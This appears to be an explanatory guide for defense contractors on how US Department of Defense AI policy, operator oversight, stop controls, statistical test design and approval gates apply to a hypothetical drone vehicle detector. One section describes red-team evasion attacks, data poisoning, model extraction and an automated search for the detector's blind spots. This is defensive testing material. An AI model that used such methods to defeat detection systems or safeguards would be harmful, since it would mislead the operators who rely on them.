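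Projects must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This record goes with the software bill of materials, the list of components in a product. Code.mil's *Play*, guidance for the Department's software teams, describes a similar "AI Bill of Materials" from an earlier draft instruction. For the detector, a note attached to each code change could identify the assistant, its version and the human reviewer. If a security flaw later turns up in code from one version of the assistant, the company can find all the other code that version generated.

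The restrictions on data may disrupt a contractor's work more. Engineers are not allowed to put the Department's non-public code, specifications or documents into a generative AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the Department's information systems. Pasting an Army interface specification into an ordinary commercial assistant would break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers code the company wrote and owns, so the company should ask the contracting officer before its engineers start work.

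Another part of the instruction covers AI products such as the detector. Components must set measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them in use. They must also design and deploy AI to "minimize unintended bias", the wording of the 2020 "equitable" principle. The Department included this idea in an instruction approved in August, although the White House's June list has no equivalent.

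### What the operator sees and confirms

Records help people investigate mistakes, but the "responsible" and "governable" principles also require that operators be able to prevent them. This depends heavily on the display, which should show whether marking is on, which version is running, how old each mark is, and whether the company has tested the system over the terrain below the drone. Without the terrain information, the display looks the same over snow as over desert, even if the company has tested the system over only one of them.

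The designers must also decide which actions need confirmation. Asking for it everywhere is a mistake, because people who confirm dozens of harmless actions an hour stop reading the question. For the vehicle detector, a reasonable division would be:

| Action | Confirmation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all marking | None | Any delay could do harm |
| Restart marking | Yes | The fault may still be there |
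| Reject a mark | None, but the operator can bring it back | A slip could hide an army truck |
| Send a mark to the intelligence officer | Yes, after opening the close-up | It could lead to a strike |
| Lower the confidence setting | Yes, by a supervisor | It changes what every operator sees |

### Why operators accept wrong advice

Confirmation protects people only if operators are willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, has already contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned in training to trust the software.

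Holbrook and colleagues measured the effect in two experiments with more than 500 people in all, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight pictures, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

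Participants usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed, and did so about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment, even though the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

This is strong evidence that people will follow bad advice on a grave decision when they are unsure, but it doesn't predict how often an Army operator will confirm a wrong mark. The participants weren't trained operators and had to rely on memory, while the detector's operator can watch the video again. The detector's advice is also better than random, so some reliance on it is sensible. The company still has to measure R1 with real operators, ideally late in a shift as well as at the start.

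Training may not solve the problem. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study measured existing knowledge and did not train anyone, so it doesn't show what a course would do. But it is a reason not to assume that an hour's introduction to AI will make operators more careful.

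Time pressure is likely to make the bias worse. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is not a measurement, but a design team can test it by running the same replay at several speeds.

The team can also ask the operator to classify a vehicle before showing the software's label. This lets the operator form an independent judgment, but each check takes longer and the queue grows. Participants in Holbrook's experiments also answered before they heard the robot, and most still deferred to it, so the company should test this design before paying for it.

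### Stopping the software

R5 allows two seconds between the stop command and the last new mark. The command could hide the marks on one screen, shut down the software on the drone, or restore an earlier version of the software. Hiding the marks is quick, but the software may continue to send them to a second operator. The designers should list every place a mark can go and make sure the command reaches each one. They also need a way to withdraw confirmed marks, because the intelligence officer may already be planning a patrol based on them.

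Accuracy tests don't show whether any of this works. For instance, the display queue releases two marks a minute, so if the stop command shuts down the software on the drone but leaves ten marks in the queue, new marks will keep appearing for five minutes. The system would then fail R5 even if the detector passed every accuracy test and the queue and the stop command each worked as designed.

Testers should try the stop command with a full queue, an overloaded processor, a frozen program and a software update in progress. They should also check that marking stays off after a restart until the operator turns it on. They should repeat these tests for every release, because a small change to the display can break the stop command without affecting detection.

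The stop command also shouldn't depend on the program it stops, because a frozen program can't respond to a command. Many safety-critical systems use a watchdog, a small separate circuit or program that receives a regular signal from the main program and shuts that program down or restarts it if the signal stops. The detector's watchdog should shut the program down and leave it off.

The operator must also notice that something is wrong, and this may take much longer than two seconds. The display can help by tracking how often operators reject marks and alerting them when the rate jumps. If they normally reject about 70 percent in an area full of civilian traffic, a sudden rise to 95 percent suggests a fault. But the alert won't work if operators confirm marks without looking, because the rejection rate won't rise.

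If the radio link fails, the operator can't stop the software on the drone. Suppose the link drops for 90 seconds while the software keeps marking vehicles and storing the marks. When the link returns, the marks arrive together, and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour may be 1.25 kilometres from where its mark appears. A safer design pauses marking after a few seconds without a link, keeps recording video, and labels any stored marks with their age. Marking should resume only when the operator restarts it. Testers can check this on the ground by cutting the link at awkward moments, such as just after the operator presses stop.

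### Directive 3000.09 and autonomy in weapons

If the detector helped to aim a weapon, a more demanding policy, Directive 3000.09, would apply. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A 2023 revision added the five principles, a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons in it.

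The central standard in the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target might satisfy it. This lets the standard apply to very different weapons, but nobody can test against it as written. The directive assigned CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn the five principles into "concrete, testable requirements". A contractor whose program office has no such requirements should propose its own measures, such as R1.

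The design rules require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. When the link to the operator is down, it can't get that input, so it must be able to end the attack on its own. The display must show the system's status and distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. Trained operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

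Testers must use realistic conditions, include enemies who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also confirm that the Department can quickly reprogram the AI, and test again after later changes to make sure these haven't weakened critical safety features.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before development, they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for demonstrated results, trained operators, a monitoring system and a completed legal review.

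Whether a product needs this review depends on what its operator decides:

| Product | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The detector on an unarmed surveillance drone | Outside the directive | No |
| The detector on an armed drone whose operator selects each vehicle to attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| An armed drone that attacks any tank of a given model in an area | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
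| A supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a sudden drone attack | Autonomous weapon, but exempt | No |

The operator of the drone in the third row chose a model of tank and launched the drone. But a type of target isn't a "specific target group" under the directive, so the software selects the targets.

The exemption for defending bases also covers vehicles and vessels with people on board. Other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force such as jamming. All of these apply only to attacks on materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's design and testing rules.

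A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new reviews. A contractor that retrains a target recogniser will need version records and test results to show whether the change is substantial. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the Secretary to give notice of such waivers. The review has probably affected few products, since Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019.

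### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending on 24 July. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is the latest available. The Department may have issued a revision without publishing it, so a contractor should ask the program office whether it has and get the answer in writing.

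Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that Hegseth's January strategy "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement, which seems to go too far. The strategy puts speed first, and that may well weaken the requirement in practice. But the White House probably would not have ordered an update to the directive in June if the directive's central standard had already been removed.

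A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid revision of the directive could pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Department would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. A revision could also affect products that the directive doesn't cover, because the Department of Defense's manual for operational tests of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), takes part of its authority from the directive.

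The 2023 text does not cover the vehicle detector because its drone is unarmed, even though a wrong mark could lead another aircraft to destroy a farmer's truck. The update could change this by redefining what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS has identified a gap, but a broad definition could also cover maps, databases and translation tools, leaving reviewers less time for the most dangerous systems. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes particular targets, which would include the detector.

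Congress may settle part of this. A June 2026 Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would apply rules on human judgment to autonomous weapons and to "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include the detector. It would also require that human operators keep a way to shut down systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". The 2020 "governable" principle does not specify whether a person or a mechanism performs the shutdown, so a watchdog alone might satisfy the principle but not the bill.

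NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes Senate provisions on human judgment and incident reports, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a panel approved rules in this area. The panel's approval doesn't make the rules law, but a contractor still designing its detector can add a stop control and an incident log fairly cheaply now. Adding them to a fielded drone would cost far more.

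## Deciding how much testing is enough

Under requirement R2, the vehicle detector must mark at least 90 percent of military vehicles in each of six conditions, but R2 doesn't specify how many vehicles to test. Suppose testers drive ten army trucks through a forest at night and the detector marks nine. That is 90 percent, but a detector that finds only 75 percent of trucks in the long run would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. The program office and the company should therefore agree on the number of trials, and on what counts as a trial, before either sees a result.

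### Why learned software is harder to test

A tester of ordinary software usually has a specification that defines the right output. If a program converts map coordinates, a formula gives the correct answer for every input, and the tester can concentrate on values where programmers tend to make mistakes, such as positions near the poles. Nobody can write an equivalent formula for recognising an army truck seen through branches from 1,000 metres. The company's labelled images serve as the specification instead, so it doesn't cover any case missing from those images.

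The results also depend on the training data and apply only to the weights that were tested. If the company adds 5,000 images of towns and retrains the detector, its performance in forest may change even though the code stays the same. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI, tells testers to allow for such changes even when a model is retrained on the same images.

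Failures tend to cluster as well. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with speed and height, and engineers can use physics to predict where the exceptions will be, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contrasts this with learned software, in which a small change in input can cause a large change in output, usually with no theory to predict where. The vehicle detector might work well at 800 and 1,000 metres but miss most trucks at 900 metres when the sun is low, because few training images combined that height with long shadows. An average over all heights would hide the problem. The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

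CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) told programs that nobody can test all operating conditions and that there is no "magic" number for Responsible AI as a whole. CDAO recommended combining several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance-case framework for the Department, meant to speed up fielding without overlooking critical risks. The claim that the vehicle detector works in forest at night could rest on a count of successful trials, a search for the worst cases and a check of the simulator against real flights.

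### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test plan requires every trial to succeed. Let *p* be the success rate required by the contract. A detector whose true rate is *p* will succeed in all *n* independent trials with probability *pⁿ*, and a worse detector will do so less often. If the testers choose *n* so that *pⁿ* is at most 0.05, a detector with a true rate below *p* has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

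Taking logarithms of *pⁿ* ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ln(*p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(*p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate to show | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials.

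Statisticians call this showing a rate "with 95 percent confidence", meaning that the test passes an inadequate detector at most one time in 20. A detector that passes isn't necessarily 95 percent likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test. The 95 percent figure is a convention, and the parties can choose another. Showing a 90 percent rate takes 16 trials at 80 percent confidence and 44 at 99 percent. A program office should ask for more confidence when a wrong decision could kill someone.

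Testing R2 under all six conditions takes at least 6 × 29 = 174 trials. The same formula applies to the other requirements. To show that the detector meets R4's limit of marking at most 5 percent of civilian vehicles, the testers need 59 civilian vehicles with no wrong marks. If the program office adopts the stricter limit of 1.9 percent, which would make half the marks correct in the earlier example, they need 157 vehicles, again with no wrong marks.

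R1 requires operators to reject 45 of 50 deliberately wrong marks, but that 90 percent score shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is at least 80 percent. The stop command in R5 is much easier to test thoroughly. If a computer on the ground can run one stop every ten seconds, 2,995 stops take a little over eight hours. For the test to be thorough, the program has to vary the circumstances instead of repeating the same stop.

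### The risks for buyer and seller

*Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter in an engineering book, describes such tests as faster and cheaper than the alternatives, but a single failure can make the whole demonstration fail. The seller bears that risk. A detector with a true rate of 95 percent, well above the requirement, passes a 29-trial test only about 23 percent of the time (0.95²⁹) and would pass all six tests about once in 7,500 attempts. Even a detector that finds 99 percent of vehicles everywhere would pass all six only 17 percent of the time.

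The parties can allow some misses if they also add trials. The buyer's risk is the chance that a detector passes the test for a condition even though its detection rate there is below 90 percent. Each row of this table keeps that risk at 5 percent or less in each condition.

| Trials per condition | Misses allowed | Trials in all | 95 percent detector passes one condition | It passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
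| 29 | 0 | 174 | 23% | 0.01% |
| 46 | 1 | 276 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 61 | 2 | 366 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 179 | 11 | 1,074 | 81% | 29% |

This good detector would need more than 300 trials per condition, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of passing in all six conditions. The buyer's protection would stay the same, and the extra trials would mainly protect the seller from bad luck. Whoever pays for them, the bidder should work out these odds before signing, because a company that agrees to 29 trials without a miss will probably fail.

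The program office could save money by pooling the conditions. It could run 174 trials, 29 in each condition, and allow ten misses in total. A detector that finds 95 percent of vehicles in every condition would pass about three times in four. But a detector that finds 98 percent in five conditions and only 70 percent in forest at night would also pass more than a third of the time, putting soldiers who rely on it there at risk.

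A limit of four misses in any single condition would remove most of that danger. The detector with the 70 percent rate would then pass less than 4 percent of the time, while the good detector would still pass nearly 75 percent of the time. But a detector that finds 80 percent in forest at night would stay within the limit about 28 percent of the time, so passing wouldn't prove 90 percent in each condition, and the parties would have to reword R2 to match. This compromise might be acceptable for a detector whose marks a person checks carefully, but it would be hard to defend for one that aimed a weapon.

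The contract should also limit retesting. A detector with a true detection rate of 90 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing one 29-trial test, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the company fails, it should explain the misses and correct the cause. The corrected detector should then be tested in new trials with new vehicles and places, because running it on the old video would show only that the company had fixed the examples it had seen.

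The Department has no common figure for any of this. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service's test authority sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios, and none has to accept another's conclusions. If the Air Force certified software that predicts engine faults, the Navy would test it again from the start before using it on ship turbines. Some of that repetition is sensible because the engines differ, but a company that sells the vehicle detector to two services should ask both for their thresholds, then plan one set of trials that meets the stricter ones.

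### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make the same result more likely in the next. Frames of a single video badly violate this assumption. A ten-second clip of one truck at 30 frames a second has 300 frames. If the detector marks the truck in all of them, a careless tester could report 300 successes and a 99 percent rate, even though the test covered only one truck in one place under the same lighting. If a branch had hidden the truck's cab, the detector might have missed the truck in every frame.

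Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of observations, *m* is the number in each group, and *r* is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.9 between frames, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 1.1 independent trials.

The problem also affects trucks filmed on the same flight, which share the weather, the camera and often the road. Suppose the testers film 30 trucks in forest, ten on each of three flights, with a correlation of 0.2 within each flight. They count as only about 11 independent trials. To reach the equivalent of 29 at ten trucks per flight, the testers would need 82 trucks and at least nine flights. The formula is a rough guide, but it shows why a test plan should state the number of flights, places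 and days as well as the number of vehicles. A reasonable definition of a trial for R2 is one vehicle on one pass at a place the testers haven't used before.

Trials also lose their value if the developers have seen the data. The guidebook describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing. The Department of Defense's manual goes further and requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers don't see. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain it. For the vehicle detector, staff at an Army range could film the range's own trucks and give the company only the scores. The company will reasonably want to see the clips where the detector missed a truck, but each clip it sees becomes development data, and the testers have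 to replace it.

### Choosing the conditions

Even "forest by night" covers many situations. Suppose the testers want to vary terrain (three kinds), time of day (two), height (three), weather (three), camouflage netting (with or without) and the 12 vehicle types. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 1,296 combinations, too many to fly. If the testers pick whichever are convenient, they may film most of the forest trucks in clear weather and not learn how haze affects the results.

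A designed experiment chooses the combinations in advance so that a small number of runs is as informative as possible. One form, combinatorial testing, can cover every pair of settings for these factors at least once in 36 runs, such as forest with haze, or netting with each type of truck. If the plan includes each combination of terrain and time of day six times, running the plan five times, at different places, gives 180 runs, or 30 for each of R2's six conditions. That meets the minimum of 29 without leaving the choice of weather to chance.

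A plan that covers every pair of conditions might still miss some combinations of three, such as forest with haze and netting. Covering every combination of three would take at least 108 runs. Changing the arrangement in each of the five repeats covers many of them without adding runs.

The plan also affects what the 90 percent means. If half the trucks in the test have netting but only a tenth of those in the field do, the test will probably understate the detection rate the Army would see. The testers can report separate results for trucks with and without netting, then weight the average by the mix expected in the field. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble both the training data and conditions in the field. The test is too easy if its data are nearly identical to the training data, and irrelevant if they are unlike anything in the field.

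Designed experiments were developed for systems whose behaviour changes smoothly as conditions change. An engineer who tests a radio at 500 and 1,500 metres can usually estimate how it performs at 1,000. According to the guidebook, such estimates for learned software tend to exaggerate how predictable the system is and miss its worst behaviour. The 180 runs can show the detector's average performance under the planned mix of conditions, but they could easily miss the fault at 900 metres in low sun.

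### What simulation can and cannot replace

A simulator can show thousands of virtual trucks from every height and at every sun angle for little more than the cost of computing. It can also show situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage, such as vehicles under fire, and repeat them with only one detail changed. This makes it good for finding faults and choosing which real flights to pay for.

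Simulated successes are poor substitutes for the 29 trials. With a million virtual trucks, the statistical uncertainty almost disappears, but any difference between the simulator and the world remains. These differences matter more for learned software because it can rely on features that people don't notice. If the simulator draws every leaf with slightly too sharp an edge, a virtual truck may stand out to the detector in a way that no real truck would, and a person reviewing the images could fail to see why.

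The testers can check the simulator by recreating flights they have already made. If the detector finds 92 percent of trucks in the simulated forest and 78 percent in the real one, the simulated forest results shouldn't count towards R2, though they may still help find faults. Matching results over desert wouldn't make the forest results trustworthy. According to the guidebook, the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time with realistic sensor inputs, because a simplified copy can hide important failures. This requires the government to have rights to the software and people who can keep it working in the simulator, so a program office that wants its own simulator has to arrange for both in the contract.

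### Attacking the detector on purpose

Ordinary trials don't test the vehicle detector against an enemy trying to defeat it, so testers also need a red team, a group whose job is to make the system fail. The team might cut branches to break up a truck's outline, paint patterns on the roof, park among farm machinery or build plywood decoys. Such attacks, which disguise the input to a finished model, are called evasion. The manual also requires survivability tests to include data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test the model), interrogation (querying a system to learn about it) and extraction (drawing specific information out of it).

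Much of the search can be automated. A program starts with a simulated truck that the detector marks with a score of 0.71, then changes the shadow, angle or netting slightly, keeping each change that lowers the score. Once the detector no longer marks the truck, the program tests nearby settings to measure the blind spot. Because each result determines the next test, this method can find faults that a fixed test plan could miss. The testers should then recreate the worst cases with a real truck, since some will be caused by the simulator rather than the detector.

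Results from a red team's search should never go into the detection rate, because the team was looking for failures. If it hides 20 of 25 trucks from the detector, that isn't a score of 20 percent on R2. But a high score on R2 doesn't cancel the red team's finding. A separate requirement can cover such attacks if it limits the attacker's time and materials. Without limits, the team could always defeat the detector, for example by putting the truck in a barn. The requirement might state that a team with two days and $500 of materials shall not reduce detection below 70 percent.

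These attacks may not yet be routine, since Courtney recommends making adversarial security testing part of operational testing.

### The X-62A flights

Few military AI tests have enough published detail for outsiders to apply this arithmetic. Tests of the X-62A are a partial exception. The aircraft is a modified F-16 that software trained by machine learning can fly while pilots on board stand ready to take over. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

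Software agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over several days. In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, programme manager Ryan Hefron said the team varied the starting conditions and the simulated opponents. The team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". In a separate Air Force Research Laboratory programme on the same aircraft, the team could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. An official called the aircraft's safety system key to faster testing.

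In 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

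That record is impressive, but it is only modest evidence of safety. If all 21 flights had been independent trials of the same software, completing them without an intervention would show with 95 percent confidence that at least 87 percent of such flights need none. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The team was improving the system between flights, as developmental testing is meant to allow, so the flights can't be treated as repeated trials of the same software.

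The 2025 Have Remy project was a clearer example of a staged design. Students at the school and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that dozens of agents went through simplified, randomised simulations, and the best moved up to medium- and then high-fidelity ones. At least five reached the last stage, which was about half a dozen live flights against simulated missiles. A trial ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded the safety limits. In one trial, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, and the crew floated in their seats.

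Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 live test points. The company calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust", and the participants agreed that the method worked, but none of them published a success rate. That was reasonable because some of the missiles were impossible to evade and the aim was to see whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation. But outsiders can't check the claim of robust transfer without a measure of how closely the two matched. Divided evenly among five agents, 100 live points would also give only 20 each, too few to show a 90 percent success rate for any agent even if every test succeeded.

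*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed several things missing from the X-62A's tests at the time, including real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. A project called HAVE HEAT added a real-world sensor in April 2026. An agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel project tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

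A Lockheed Martin executive said the flights demonstrated that the AI works "effectively and reliably". The company didn't publish the number of attempts, so 27 successes could mean 27 out of 27 or 27 out of 40. If the agent never failed and the intercepts were independent, 27 successes would show a success rate of at least 89.5 percent. If conditions varied so little within a flight that each flight amounts to one trial, eight flights without a failure would show only that the rate is at least 69 percent. The flights are good evidence that the agent can intercept a jet using a real sensor, and the company could make them better evidence of reliability by publishing the number of attempts.

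### Testing language models and agents

The Department of Defense's written procedures are less detailed for newer kinds of AI. Its manual for operational tests excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions, until test methods mature. In February 2025, the Department's guidebook described the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy. Such testing is difficult partly because people use language models for tasks their developers never trained them to do. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does the specified one.

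Researchers have started to build military tests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. It measured accuracy and refusals, and found critical gaps. The prompts fall into 12 categories, with an average of 43 in each. By the zero-failure rule, 43 prompts are enough to show a 90 percent success rate in a category if the model makes no mistakes. If it makes one, showing that rate takes 46. This calculation is generous to the test, because the prompts aren't a random sample of what officers will ask. A model may also answer a question about the law of war correctly, but fail to notice that the law applies when it is halfway through planning a patrol.

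*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and warns that tests that leave out legal and ethical limits create "false confidence". Closed models consistently did better than open ones. A contractor that chooses an open-weight model so that the government can run it on its own computers therefore can't treat the best commercial model's scores as evidence about the model it will deliver.

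Writing good test questions takes a lot of work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) grades question sets by how much experts were involved. Military experts write every question and answer in a "gold" set without AI. In a "silver" set, AI helps and experts check the results, while a "bronze" set has had no expert review. The sets are private, which helps keep them out of training data, but US military members and civil servants can request an audit. A contractor could use bronze questions for daily development and save the gold ones for acceptance testing.

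The zero-failure rule also works for a language model that summarises the vehicle detector's flights. To show that at least 99 percent of summaries contain no invented vehicles, the testers need 299 summaries without any, each from a different flight log. Summarising the same log 299 times would mainly measure the model's consistency on that one log.

Testers should try an agent on the whole task when the task takes many steps. If an agent plans a drone's route in 20 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes the route without an error only about 82 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. Testers who scored the steps separately would report 99 percent. They should count each complete route as one trial and run the agent on a copy of the planning system, so that its errors can't affect a real drone.

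## Getting approval and keeping the system checked after delivery

After the vehicle detector finishes its trials, soldiers still can't use it until several officials approve it. The table shows the four approval gates in their usual order. Work on all four should start early, because the security paperwork can take longer than the test flights.

| Gate | Who decides | What the contractor hands over | If the product fails |
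|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | The program manager, advised by the government test team | Test versions, data and model cards, the company's own results | Fix and retest, or change the requirement |
| Operational test | The service's test agency reports, then an acquisition official decides | A system close to the final product, plus access to the model, its data and its version records | Fix, field with limits, or field anyway |
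| Authorization to operate | The authorizing official for the network | Security plan, list of components, scan results, list of known flaws | Refusal, or approval with conditions |
| Safety and legal review of weapons | Officials who may accept the risk; military lawyers | Hazard analysis, description of the weapon, test results | Redesign, restrict the use or stop |

### What happens at each gate

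Problems are least expensive to fix during developmental testing, because the design can still change. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense urges government test teams to join a program before its requirements are final and to check that an affordable test could show whether each requirement is met. If the detector misses a requirement, the program manager can send it back to be fixed, accept the shortfall or ask the requirement's owner to relax the requirement. The contract determines who pays for the repair, and under a fixed-price contract the company normally does.

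In an operational test, soldiers use the detector on the drone and ground station they will have in the field. The Department of Defense's manual for these tests, DoDM 5000.101, tells testers to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, the model's design and trained weights, and the training settings. A company that regards its weights as a trade secret should know this before it bids. The White House budget office's advice against demanding weights doesn't apply here, because it concerns language models.

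Testers must also allow for compression. If the company trains the detector on large computers and then shrinks the model to fit the drone's small processor, the smaller version may miss trucks that the original detected. Scores from the large computers are therefore weak evidence of how well the product works.

The manual also has testers evaluate the system against the five principles, and the test strategy must "document and demonstrate alignment" with them. For details the manual refers to CDAO's Toolkit, so a voluntary tool is the closest thing to grading criteria. The manual's glossary defines equitable AI as fair and operating "in an unbiased manner", which is stricter than the 2020 promise to minimize bias. No detector could literally meet that definition, so the company's best answer is to present its separate results for each terrain and each common type of civilian vehicle.

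The test agency reports whether the system is effective and suitable for its mission, but an acquisition official decides whether to field it and may do so even if it tested badly. Federal law limits that discretion for the largest programs, which can't go beyond low-rate production until they complete initial operational testing. The vehicle detector is probably far too small for that law to apply.

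The authorizing official judges only security, so a detector that misses half the trucks could pass. The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, allow it for testing only, or refuse. Courtney, a Navy officer, reports that the authorization process routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. In the Army, approval for the office network doesn't cover equipment in the field, so the detector might need separate assessments for a server at the base and for the drone's ground station.

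The defense act for fiscal 2026 ordered a Department-wide policy on threats specific to AI, including model tampering, data leakage and model extraction, so the company should expect to explain how it protects the weights as they move from its computers to the drone. The Department also announced a successor to its security risk framework in September 2025, so the company should ask the official's staff which process they follow.

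The unarmed vehicle detector needs no legal review as a weapon. If the Army mounted it on an armed drone to help aim missiles, an official would first have to accept the remaining safety risk. Under the Department's acquisition rules, the program manager can accept medium and low risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's acquisition chief accepts high ones. A strike on a farmer's truck counts as catastrophic, so its risk is medium if the team judges it "improbable", serious if "remote" and high if "occasional". Changing that one word can move the decision to a more junior official, which is a good reason for someone outside the project to check the estimate.

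Military lawyers then ask whether any rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. If the weapon relies on machine learning, the answer to the last question depends on test results, so the lawyers need to know how often the software wrongly marks something as a target and under what conditions the company measured this. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

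Reviewers may also face pressure to approve requests. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo telling officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers only defenses against drones. Legal reviews continue, and completed reviews go to the Department's General Counsel. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, but it gives lawyers a reason not to ask for more time on hard cases.

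### Which rule books are current

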